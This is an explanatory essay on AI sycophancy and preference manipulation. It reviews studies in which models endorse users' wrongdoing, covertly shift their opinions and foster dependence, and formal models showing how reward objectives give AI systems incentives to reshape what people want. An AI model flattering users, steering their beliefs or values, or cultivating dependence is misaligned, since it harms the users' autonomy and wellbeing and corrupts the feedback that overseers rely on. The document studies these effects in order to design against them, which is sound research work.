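Sycophancy extends beyond one bad update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 widely used models more than 11,000 descriptions of things people had done or were considering. The models approved of the person's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the descriptions came from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. When readers had ruled against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

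Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to an AI that endorsed what they had done, and the others to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the endorsed group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the conversation 9% better and were 13% more inclined to return to the AI with similar questions.

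Effects were larger in two further experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. They also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% among those who had read an endorsing one. These effects did not depend on whether participants thought the reply came from a person or a machine.

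Willingness to apologise is something like a want, so this study comes closer to the subject than most work on sycophancy. But the study had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite than they had been. Cheng and colleagues also took their measurements straight after the conversation, and someone who feels vindicated then may well apologise a few hours later.

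Whichever way the effect runs, training on the ratings would favour the endorsing AI. People were also more willing to return to it, which would help it in any comparison based on use.

### Regret in real conversations

Laboratory studies can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over a week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

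The researchers couldn't see into users' minds, so they mainly measured the potential for this. Conversations with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, such as ones in which Claude confirmed that a user was the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. When the researchers included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development.

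The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had taken on false beliefs. In 0.018%, users had done something that conflicted with their values. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which a user's value judgements had visibly been distorted.

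That category comes closest to a change in wants, but the method was badly suited to detecting it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and relied on users recognising the harm before the conversation ended. A person whose values had really changed would not regret the change, so this search would miss Final Alice, who approves of the assistant that talked her out of healthy eating. The researchers similarly compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

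The researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions from the previous year that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for every kind of distortion. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, since many of these users had already expressed regret. A reward based on these ratings would therefore discourage only the harm that users notice before they rate the exchange.

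Users gave a thumbs up or down to whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained reply. Sharma and colleagues ran a test closer to training, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the best of up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the unselected replies. The reward model was less biased than raw user approval, but it wouldn't have corrected the problem.

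### People's views and wants over time

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues such as the death penalty. An AI offered to complete their sentences with suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the AI held views closer to its position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it occurred even among people who had not accepted the suggested text. Participants did not notice that their views had changed. Warning them about the bias beforehand or explaining it afterwards did not reduce the effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly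 Shifts Human Opinions*.

The researchers built that bias in deliberately rather than training the assistant on approval, and they surveyed people straight after the writing task, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which talking to an AI did durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. That experiment changed what people believed rather than what they wanted, and probably for the better.

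The best evidence that AI can change what people want comes from research on AI companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and confiding in them. The researchers controlled this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths, which is more precise than changing its instructions and harder for users to override.

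At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to four points. Over the same month, people became sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. By the end, users of those versions were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how keen they had been at the start. About 23% of participants came to like the companion less while wanting it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one extra person develops this pattern.

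This experiment measured what real people wanted before and after, but the researchers set the AI's warmth themselves, so it doesn't establish that training on approval would produce that warmth. They also measured the change at the end of the four weeks, when participants were about to lose their companion, so it isn't clear how long it lasted. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version of the AI they talked to had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later.

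*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Nobody assigned these users to a chatbot, so other differences between them could explain part of the link. Well-being can also fall without any change in what a person wants.

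Warmth may still have commercial advantages. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking and found that scores rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level that had the strongest effect on users' attachment and their wish for more. Training would reinforce different parts of this pattern depending on what the developer measures. Ratings of a first conversation would favour the warmth that people tire of within a month. Counting how many users return the following week could reward models for increasing users' wish for more, even as those users enjoyed the conversations less.

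## Whose preferences count when preferences change

A month of conversations with a warm AI companion left people keener to have one. At the end of the month, they might have disagreed with their earlier selves about whether the AI had served them well. A developer has to settle that disagreement, because training maximises a single number, which has to reflect someone's judgement. Carroll and colleagues, who raised the same question with their example of Alice and her assistant, built a mathematical model for comparing the possible answers. Each of the eight they examined either rewards an AI for influence that people may not want or leaves it able to do very little.

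### A model of a person who can change

The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has one reward function that never changes. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in. In the main example, an AI could show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who would come to believe them. The model has five parts:

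- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states that the outside world can be in. Bob's example needs only one.
- $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, each written $\theta$. Bob has two, which we can call original Bob and converted Bob.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world and the person will be in particular states at the next step, given their states now and the AI's action. Showing Bob conspiracy theories converts him or keeps him converted, and doing nothing returns him to his original self.
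- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for a step as a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would judge it.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps the person would experience in a different state of mind. So original Bob wants the AI to stop showing him conspiracy theories if he ever becomes a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob also has preferences about what the AI should have done to original Bob.

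The model takes the reward functions as given, defining each as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if researchers applied it to the person in that state of mind. Such a method would also pick up moods, mistaken beliefs and passing temptations, so a change of mood can count as a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate a single "true" reward function from these influences. Researchers would need either a full theory of how human judgement goes wrong or a person in an ideal frame of mind, and the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

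### Bob over one, two and three steps

The two Bobs score the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, and Bob scores each step by the preferences he has when the AI acts. He starts with his original preferences, so he gives the first conspiracy theory −100. After that he is converted, and he gives each further one +100.

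| Steps | Never shows them | Always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three steps ahead converts him because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial distress.

The picture is different if one Bob judges all three steps. Original Bob gives 30 points to an AI that never shows him conspiracy theories and −300 to one that always does. Converted Bob gives them −300 and 300. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous. To define the term, let

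$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

be the total reward over $N$ steps that we should expect from policy $\pi$ if the person in state $\theta$ does all the judging. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy gives the highest $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ for every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

A reinforcement learning specialist might treat Bob's state of mind as part of the world's state and use a single reward function that takes it into account, but someone would still have to choose how that function scores changes in his preferences. The obvious choice is to score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, which is the calculation that leads the AI to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any rule for scoring whole histories, provided its states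 record the full history, but this doesn't determine which rule to use.

Original Bob's score for becoming a conspiracy theorist would have to be below −8,900, instead of −100, to outweigh everything that followed over 100 steps. He might score it that low if he really hated the idea, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and each could keep adjusting his scores indefinitely to outweigh the other's. Adding their scores together also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

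The assumption can matter even when the person's different selves agree. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state of mind, and at 25 and 20 in the other. In both states this person would rather the AI did nothing. But both options score 20 points higher in the second state, so an AI that adds up the scores given at each step will push the person into it. Over ten steps it can earn 185 points, compared with 50 if it does nothing, as both selves prefer.

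Knowing everyone's preference scores wouldn't always be enough to find the right answer. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wishes the AI would nudge her whenever she is tired. Her example is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and no formula that uses only these scores can do both. Carroll and colleagues accept that a better model could in principle include whatever distinguishes the two cases, but they expect it to be very hard in practice to collect everything that matters.

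### Eight objectives

In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the reward that the person in state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. The states $\theta_0$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_N$ are the person's states of mind at the start, at step $t$ and at the end, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. For each of the first seven objectives, the AI chooses the policy that maximizes the formula's expected value. In one case, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate living as one.

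| Objective | Formula | The thought behind it | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if there are three or more steps |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_N}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | An AI gains nothing from changes that its objective ignores | Keeps Bob converted if he starts that way, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
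| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | People also change without AI, so the AI should go by who they would have become | Makes Derek an unhappy poet, since without the AI he would still long to be one |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies under which the person changes exactly as they would without the AI | If influence is impossible, real-time judgements are safe | Never nudges Diana, and would rule out a therapy chatbot that worked |
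| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future won't try to shape it | Keeps Bob converted if he starts that way |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | One state of mind is the right one to judge by | Someone has to choose it, and even a good choice can lead to Derek's unhappiness |
| ParetoUD | $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$, choosing a policy that no other such policy improves on for one $\theta$ without being worse for another | The AI should leave no version of the person worse off than if it did nothing | Never nudges Diana |

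An AI that maximizes final reward converts Bob in a single step because only converted Bob's ratings count. He gives 100 points to the conspiracy theory that converted him, while original Bob would give only 10 to being left alone. The real-time objective at least includes original Bob's distress.

Developers already use methods that resemble most of these objectives, usually without having chosen between them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term clicks resembles the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The robot that learned to do a backflip was closer to the final objective, because the person judged each clip after watching it. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles different objectives depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a word or part of a word, the training resembles the final objective,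 because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, when its opening lines may have flattered them or impressed them with an air of authority. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain sycophancy and deception. If a step is a whole reply, the training resembles the myopic objective, because it counts only the current reply.

If developers learned a user's preferences once and then trained a chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations, they would be using something like initial reward. The recommender study judged users' choices by their starting tastes, their current tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random slates, the last of which is something like natural-shift reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, is a kind of privileged reward.

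These comparisons depend on strong assumptions, including that the system can tell what state of mind each person is in and that different people change in the same ways. If these assumptions are false, the training data mixes the judgements of many people at many moments, and the trained system then optimises a privileged reward that nobody chose.

### Why a person's initial preferences are not a safe standard

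Judging by initial preferences seems cautious, since the AI can't alter them. This criterion works when Bob starts as his original self, and the AI leaves him alone permanently.

Maximising Bob's initial preferences fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants. The AI then keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returns to his original self and asks it to stop, it converts him again, because it is still maximising the scores he gave as a conspiracy theorist. Alice would be locked in the same way if her assistant held her to her first request. Asking Bob again every month may not help, since the AI has kept him converted and he will probably say he wants more of the same. A therapy chatbot could similarly keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them at first, even after the point when he would otherwise have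 begun to question them.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of lock-in from a version of the cooking game Overcooked, which a person plays with a robot partner. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also enjoys handling onions or plates, and comes to prefer whichever they have just handled. Suppose someone who initially cares only about plates is next to the onions. They could drop one in a pot on their way back, which would take almost no time and help the score. But doing so would move their taste halfway towards onions, and they might then switch to working with onions. A robot that goes by their initial taste therefore has a reason to stand between them and the pot.

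A robot that used real-time reward would have the opposite incentive. Someone who likes onions gets three enjoyable deliveries from each soup, while someone who likes plates gets only one. The robot could therefore block the plates until the person gave up, started carrying onions instead and came to like it.

The poet example shows that initial preferences can also give an AI a reason to push someone away from them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. An assistant that judges by his initial preferences encourages him to write and then to continue, because he can fulfill his original ambition only by becoming someone who no longer wants to be a poet.

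The assistant's choice would be the same if the poet scored his life at −10,000, because his scores don't enter the calculation. Initial reward can therefore lead to results that are arbitrarily bad as judged by the person living with them. Any objective based on one fixed state of mind can have the same effect, even if that state isn't the one at the starting date.

### Past and future selves

It isn't obvious that the assistant has wronged Derek. He wanted to be a poet even if it meant giving up his happiness, and people often admire those who make that choice. The example is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man most wanted to be a poet when he was young and no longer does. Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to go for a swim tonight probably wants it only if they still feel like swimming then.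 But the young man wanted to be a poet whether or not he would go on wanting it.

If fulfilling such a desire is good for a person no matter when they had it, the older man has some reason to write poems he no longer cares about, which most people would find hard to accept. But if his old desire doesn't count because it is past, it is less clear why he should give weight now to desires he will only have in the future. Parfit used cases like this to challenge the idea that the timing of a desire within a life makes no difference. He also doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from outside time, since every judgement comes from a person at some moment. Using any formula in the table that relies on a single state of mind requires choosing such a moment.

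Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Applied to Bob, this could mean giving original Bob a weight of $w$ and converted Bob a weight of $1 - w$. Each conspiracy theory is then worth $-100w + 100(1 - w)$, and each step of doing nothing is worth $10w - 100(1 - w)$. Doing nothing is better only if $w$ is more than 200/310, or about 65%, so an AI that weighted the two Bobs equally would convert him.

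Pettigrew wrote about people making decisions for themselves, who don't usually have to worry that someone is creating new selves to sway the result. Carroll and colleagues think his proposal is a significant step forward but see problems with the weights. If people reconsider the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. The weights may also be hard to separate from the values, since original Bob's −100 presumably already reflects how little he cares about becoming a contented conspiracy theorist. Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change who we are, and has said that Pettigrew's framework doesn't convince her.

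### Changes that every version would accept

Governments and companies also influence people's choices, for instance by making one option the default. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that such a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off as judged by themselves afterwards. Converted Bob would say that he was. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that this test fails when the nudge works by manipulating people's preferences, and proposed that they should approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend the idea to an AI that acts over many steps. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

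$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

This condition lets the AI influence people as long as every version of the person thinks the result is at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Each version compares policies only by its own scores, so nobody has to decide how many of original Bob's points equal one of converted Bob's. Doing nothing always satisfies the condition, so ParetoUD also requires the AI to choose a policy that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

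Carroll and colleagues use the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can talk Taylor into either career or say nothing. Taylor would be glad of either choice after making it, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Encouraging either career is therefore unambiguously desirable, and ParetoUD rules out saying nothing.

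Different versions of a person seldom agree this much. By original Bob's scores, each conspiracy theory the AI shows him lowers the total by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so only inaction satisfies the condition. The same calculation with tired Diana's scores rules out every nudge. One version's objection is enough to rule out an action, however unlikely the person is to become that version.

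Versions of the person that could arise only through manipulation also get a veto. If the AI could teach Bob to check his sources, original Bob might welcome the lessons, but converted Bob might prefer that the AI do nothing, and the condition would then forbid them. Carroll and colleagues restrict the condition to states of mind that some policy could bring about, so a more persuasive AI would have to satisfy more possible objectors.

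However, ParetoUD doesn't always recommend inaction in difficult cases. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he always falls one short of his target. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This can satisfy ParetoUD, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But Charlie used to score his days at −1 and now scores them at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. When judging the policy as a whole, no version of Charlie takes into account that he has become harder to please.

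Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI has no unambiguously good actions available, developers should reconsider whether to build it. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh someone's past and future selves.

### Adding beliefs and limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they look for limits on it instead of a standard that every version of the person accepts. They also add to the model. A person's preferences $\theta_t$ now have layers, from short-term wants to lasting values, and the model tracks the person's beliefs $b_t$ separately. The state of the world $x_t$, the preferences and the beliefs all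 change together:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the AI's action, and $m_t$ is how the interaction is set up, such as how an app frames the options. Designers and institutions decide $m_t$, so the model can separate the influence of the trained system from that of the product around it.

The AI then does as well as it can by its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to limits on how it may change them:

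- Inner coherence limits how far the AI may set a person's layers of preference against each other. For example, someone who takes on more work to support their family may end up neglecting them.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person may regret what happened, judged by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast their preferences may move away from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with a human tutor.
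- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs shape their preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Tracking beliefs helps with the puzzle of Bob and Diana. Converting Bob gives him false beliefs, which epistemic integrity forbids, but nudging Diana off the sofa need not give her any. Each limit also covers some cases that the others miss. Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he has no regrets once converted. Final reward has the same weakness.

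Influence that doesn't rely on falsehood is harder to restrict. An assistant that praises pears for a week may leave H with no false beliefs and no regrets, so the main protection is the limit on how far and how fast preferences may move. That limit depends on the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the permitted change, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is poor for someone with an addiction, whose preferences might get worse if nobody stepped in. Their proposal is a sketch of what a solution would have to specify, and they ran no experiments with it.

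### Lock-in across a population

Lock-in was originally a worry about whole societies, in which advanced AI might fix the values of one period in place. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how personal assistants could contribute to this by each holding back their own user. The model, from researchers at Google DeepMind, represents three things as points in a space of possible values: the user's values $V$, the assistant's picture of those values $M$, and the values $E$ that would suit current social conditions best. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, the user and the assistant change at each step by

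$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \Delta M = \lambda\,(V - M).$$

Users learn from their circumstances at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its picture of them at rate $\lambda$. The assistant also pulls users back towards that picture with strength $\alpha$. The researchers call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

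If conditions change at a steady speed, users settle into following them at a distance. Measured in steps, they are

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

behind. With the researchers' default settings, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, a user with no assistant ($\alpha = 0$) is 20 steps behind. An assistant with a pull of 0.1 makes that 40 steps, and one with a pull of 0.5 makes it 120. The assistant's picture of the user, meanwhile, is always ten steps behind the user, however strong the pull. The user therefore has no sign that anything is wrong, because the assistant seems to understand them as well as ever. The researchers call this a trust trap.

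They also simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant. After an extreme and sudden change in conditions, users whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 adapted quickly. Those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

The effect is larger if social conditions depend on what people value. Tomašev and colleagues add institutions that gradually adjust to the average user's values. Assistants that slow changes in users' values then also slow changes in institutions, which gives users less to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to public opinion as fast as people respond to their circumstances, the formula implies that society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, at a third of that speed with the default assistants, and at a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

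Influence from friends and neighbours can cause a different loss. The researchers prove that when this influence is strong enough, groups whose circumstances call for different values all converge on the average, which may suit none of them. An extended model suggests that developers could cause a similar convergence, even without strong social influence, by training every assistant on the same written principles.

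Several of these results follow from how the researchers set up the model. They assume that each period has a best set of values and that people do worse the further their own values are from it, so an assistant that slows changes in people's values is bound to do harm. In a society drifting towards cruelty, slowing those changes might be welcome, and the researchers say that they are not making ethical claims. Their simulated assistants also pull users only towards the users' own past values. None of the assistants gains by making its users easier to satisfy, so the model covers lock-in but can't show how strong an incentive to influence users would be.

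The proposed remedies raise the question of whose preferences count again. One remedy is for an assistant to weaken its pull when its user's values no longer fit the times. This requires knowing which values do fit, which amounts to a privileged reward for the whole of society. Another is for the assistant to update its picture of the user faster. If $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 with a pull of 0.1, the user's lag falls from 40 steps to 24, close to the 20 steps of someone with no assistant. But an assistant that quickly adopts whatever its user now wants follows the real-time standard. If it also planned ahead, it would have the same reason to change its user that the AI had to convert Bob.

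## Designing an AI that gains nothing by changing preferences

A designer can try to keep an assistant's score from depending on changes in what its user wants, so that the assistant gains nothing by causing them. Alternatively, the designer can let the score depend on those changes but penalize the assistant for each one, measured against how the user would have developed without the assistant. The two approaches differ most in how they treat changes that the assistant causes by accident.

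### Finding the incentive on paper

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for such links by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what directly affects what. One box in the diagram is the system's decision, another is the score it maximises, and the rest are facts about the world. A simplified diagram for a recommender has three boxes (posts, opinions and clicks) and three arrows:

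- Posts affect clicks, because people click on some posts more than others.
- Posts affect the user's opinions, because what people see influences what they think.
- Opinions affect clicks, because people click on what interests them.

The recommender can therefore raise the number of clicks directly or by way of the user's opinions. If the route through opinions makes a difference to its score, Everitt and colleagues say that it has an instrumental control incentive on them. To test for this, they imagine that the system shows its usual posts, but that the user has the opinions some other posts would have given her. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, there is an alternative decision $d$ for which

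$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

Here $U$ is the score, $X$ is the user's opinions, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score the system's actual decision would get if $X$ were as $d$ would have made it. Suppose the best policy is to show angry posts, and the user clicks on seven out of ten. If she saw the same angry posts with the opinions that calm posts would have given her, she might click on two. The system's effect on her opinions then accounts for five of the seven clicks.

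Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score. Designers can therefore spot a possible incentive before building anything. But they need to know which arrows belong in the diagram, and the arrows don't show how strong the incentive is.

The chain has to start at the decision because an agent can only control what its decision affects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that an older definition ignored this, and so implied that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so. The paper gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and can only choose whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance,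 which the choice affects, but not on student illness.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separate model of the user's original preferences, so changing her opinions no longer affects the score. The recommender still gains by choosing posts that the model expects her to like. This works only if the model accurately predicts what she would click with her original preferences. Training data from long sessions would include the effects of earlier posts on later clicks, so Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it by itself. Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection still applies, since a user who later becomes interested in politics on her own would still see almost no political posts.

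An AI has no instrumental control incentive on preferences that it changes only as a side effect. Derek's assistant judges his life by his original ambition to be a poet. It gains from his being a poet, which makes him dislike poetry, but it gains nothing from the dislike itself. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an AI has an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing. Derek's assistant has an influence incentive under that definition, although it may have no instrumental control incentive on his preferences.

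### Leaving some effects out of the score

The training method that slowed the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulated news site experiment is a more general way to cut the arrows. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designer may not trust anyone to rank them from best to worst, or may think it unethical to do so, but can still make sure that the AI gains nothing by changing them.

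They do this with a path-specific objective, which counts all the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. An ordinary objective scores an action $a$ by $\mathbb{E}[U_{a, Z_a}]$, where $Z_a$ is how the person's preferences develop after that action. The path-specific objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a, Z_{\bar a}}],$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action chosen by the designer. The AI evaluates every action as if the person's preferences would develop as they do after the default, while the rest of the world responds to the action itself.

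An invented example shows the difference. A video app shows a woman one clip today and, if she comes back, ten clips tomorrow. Today it can show a cookery clip, which she has a 50% chance of clicking, or a political rant, which she has a 20% chance of clicking. She has a 90% chance of coming back after the cookery clip and an 80% chance after the rant. The rant would also make her angry, which would raise her chance of clicking each political clip tomorrow from 20% to 70% but leave her chance of clicking a cookery clip at 50%. Tomorrow the app will show whichever kind she is more likely to click.

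Showing cookery today gives an expected 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks. Showing the rant gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 × 0.7 = 5.8, so an ordinary objective favours the rant. With the cookery clip as the default, the path-specific objective scores the rant as if she wouldn't be angry tomorrow, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.2.

| Today's clip | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
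| Cookery | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Political rant | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The app still plans ahead. It takes into account that she is less likely to return after the rant, because that effect doesn't pass through her tastes. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar choice on the simulated news site. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they thought a site should be free to earn loyalty by providing a good service.

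The app can also respond to changes it didn't plan. If the woman quarrels with her brother tonight and wants political clips tomorrow, the app will show them, because it will base tomorrow's decision on the tastes she has then. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

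The agent also takes the short way if it knocked the person into the river by mistake, as occasionally happened in a version where it sometimes acted at random. Farquhar and colleagues think we usually want this kind of flexibility. In the video app, though, it means that if a rant gets through by accident, the app will make use of the anger the rant caused.

The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how preferences would develop under a policy that the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually drift, or hold them at their present value. On the news site, all three defaults slowed the drift by similar amounts, with simulation slightly ahead. Accuracy fell only a little, and training time rose by less than 15%.

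Outside a simulation, the score is hard to measure. To evaluate the rant, the app's designers need to know how many clips a woman would click tomorrow if seeing the rant had affected her chance of returning but not her tastes, and no such woman exists. Farquhar and colleagues explain that no experiment can measure these quantities, except for effects one step ahead, so designers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Designers also have to observe people's beliefs at least partly, and decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which is a moral question.

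### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

An AI that starts out not knowing what its principal wants can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and a doctor asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. The child will score 10 points with the goal of being a banker and 1 with the goal of being a doctor, because banking provides rewards more easily.

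How much the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would say:

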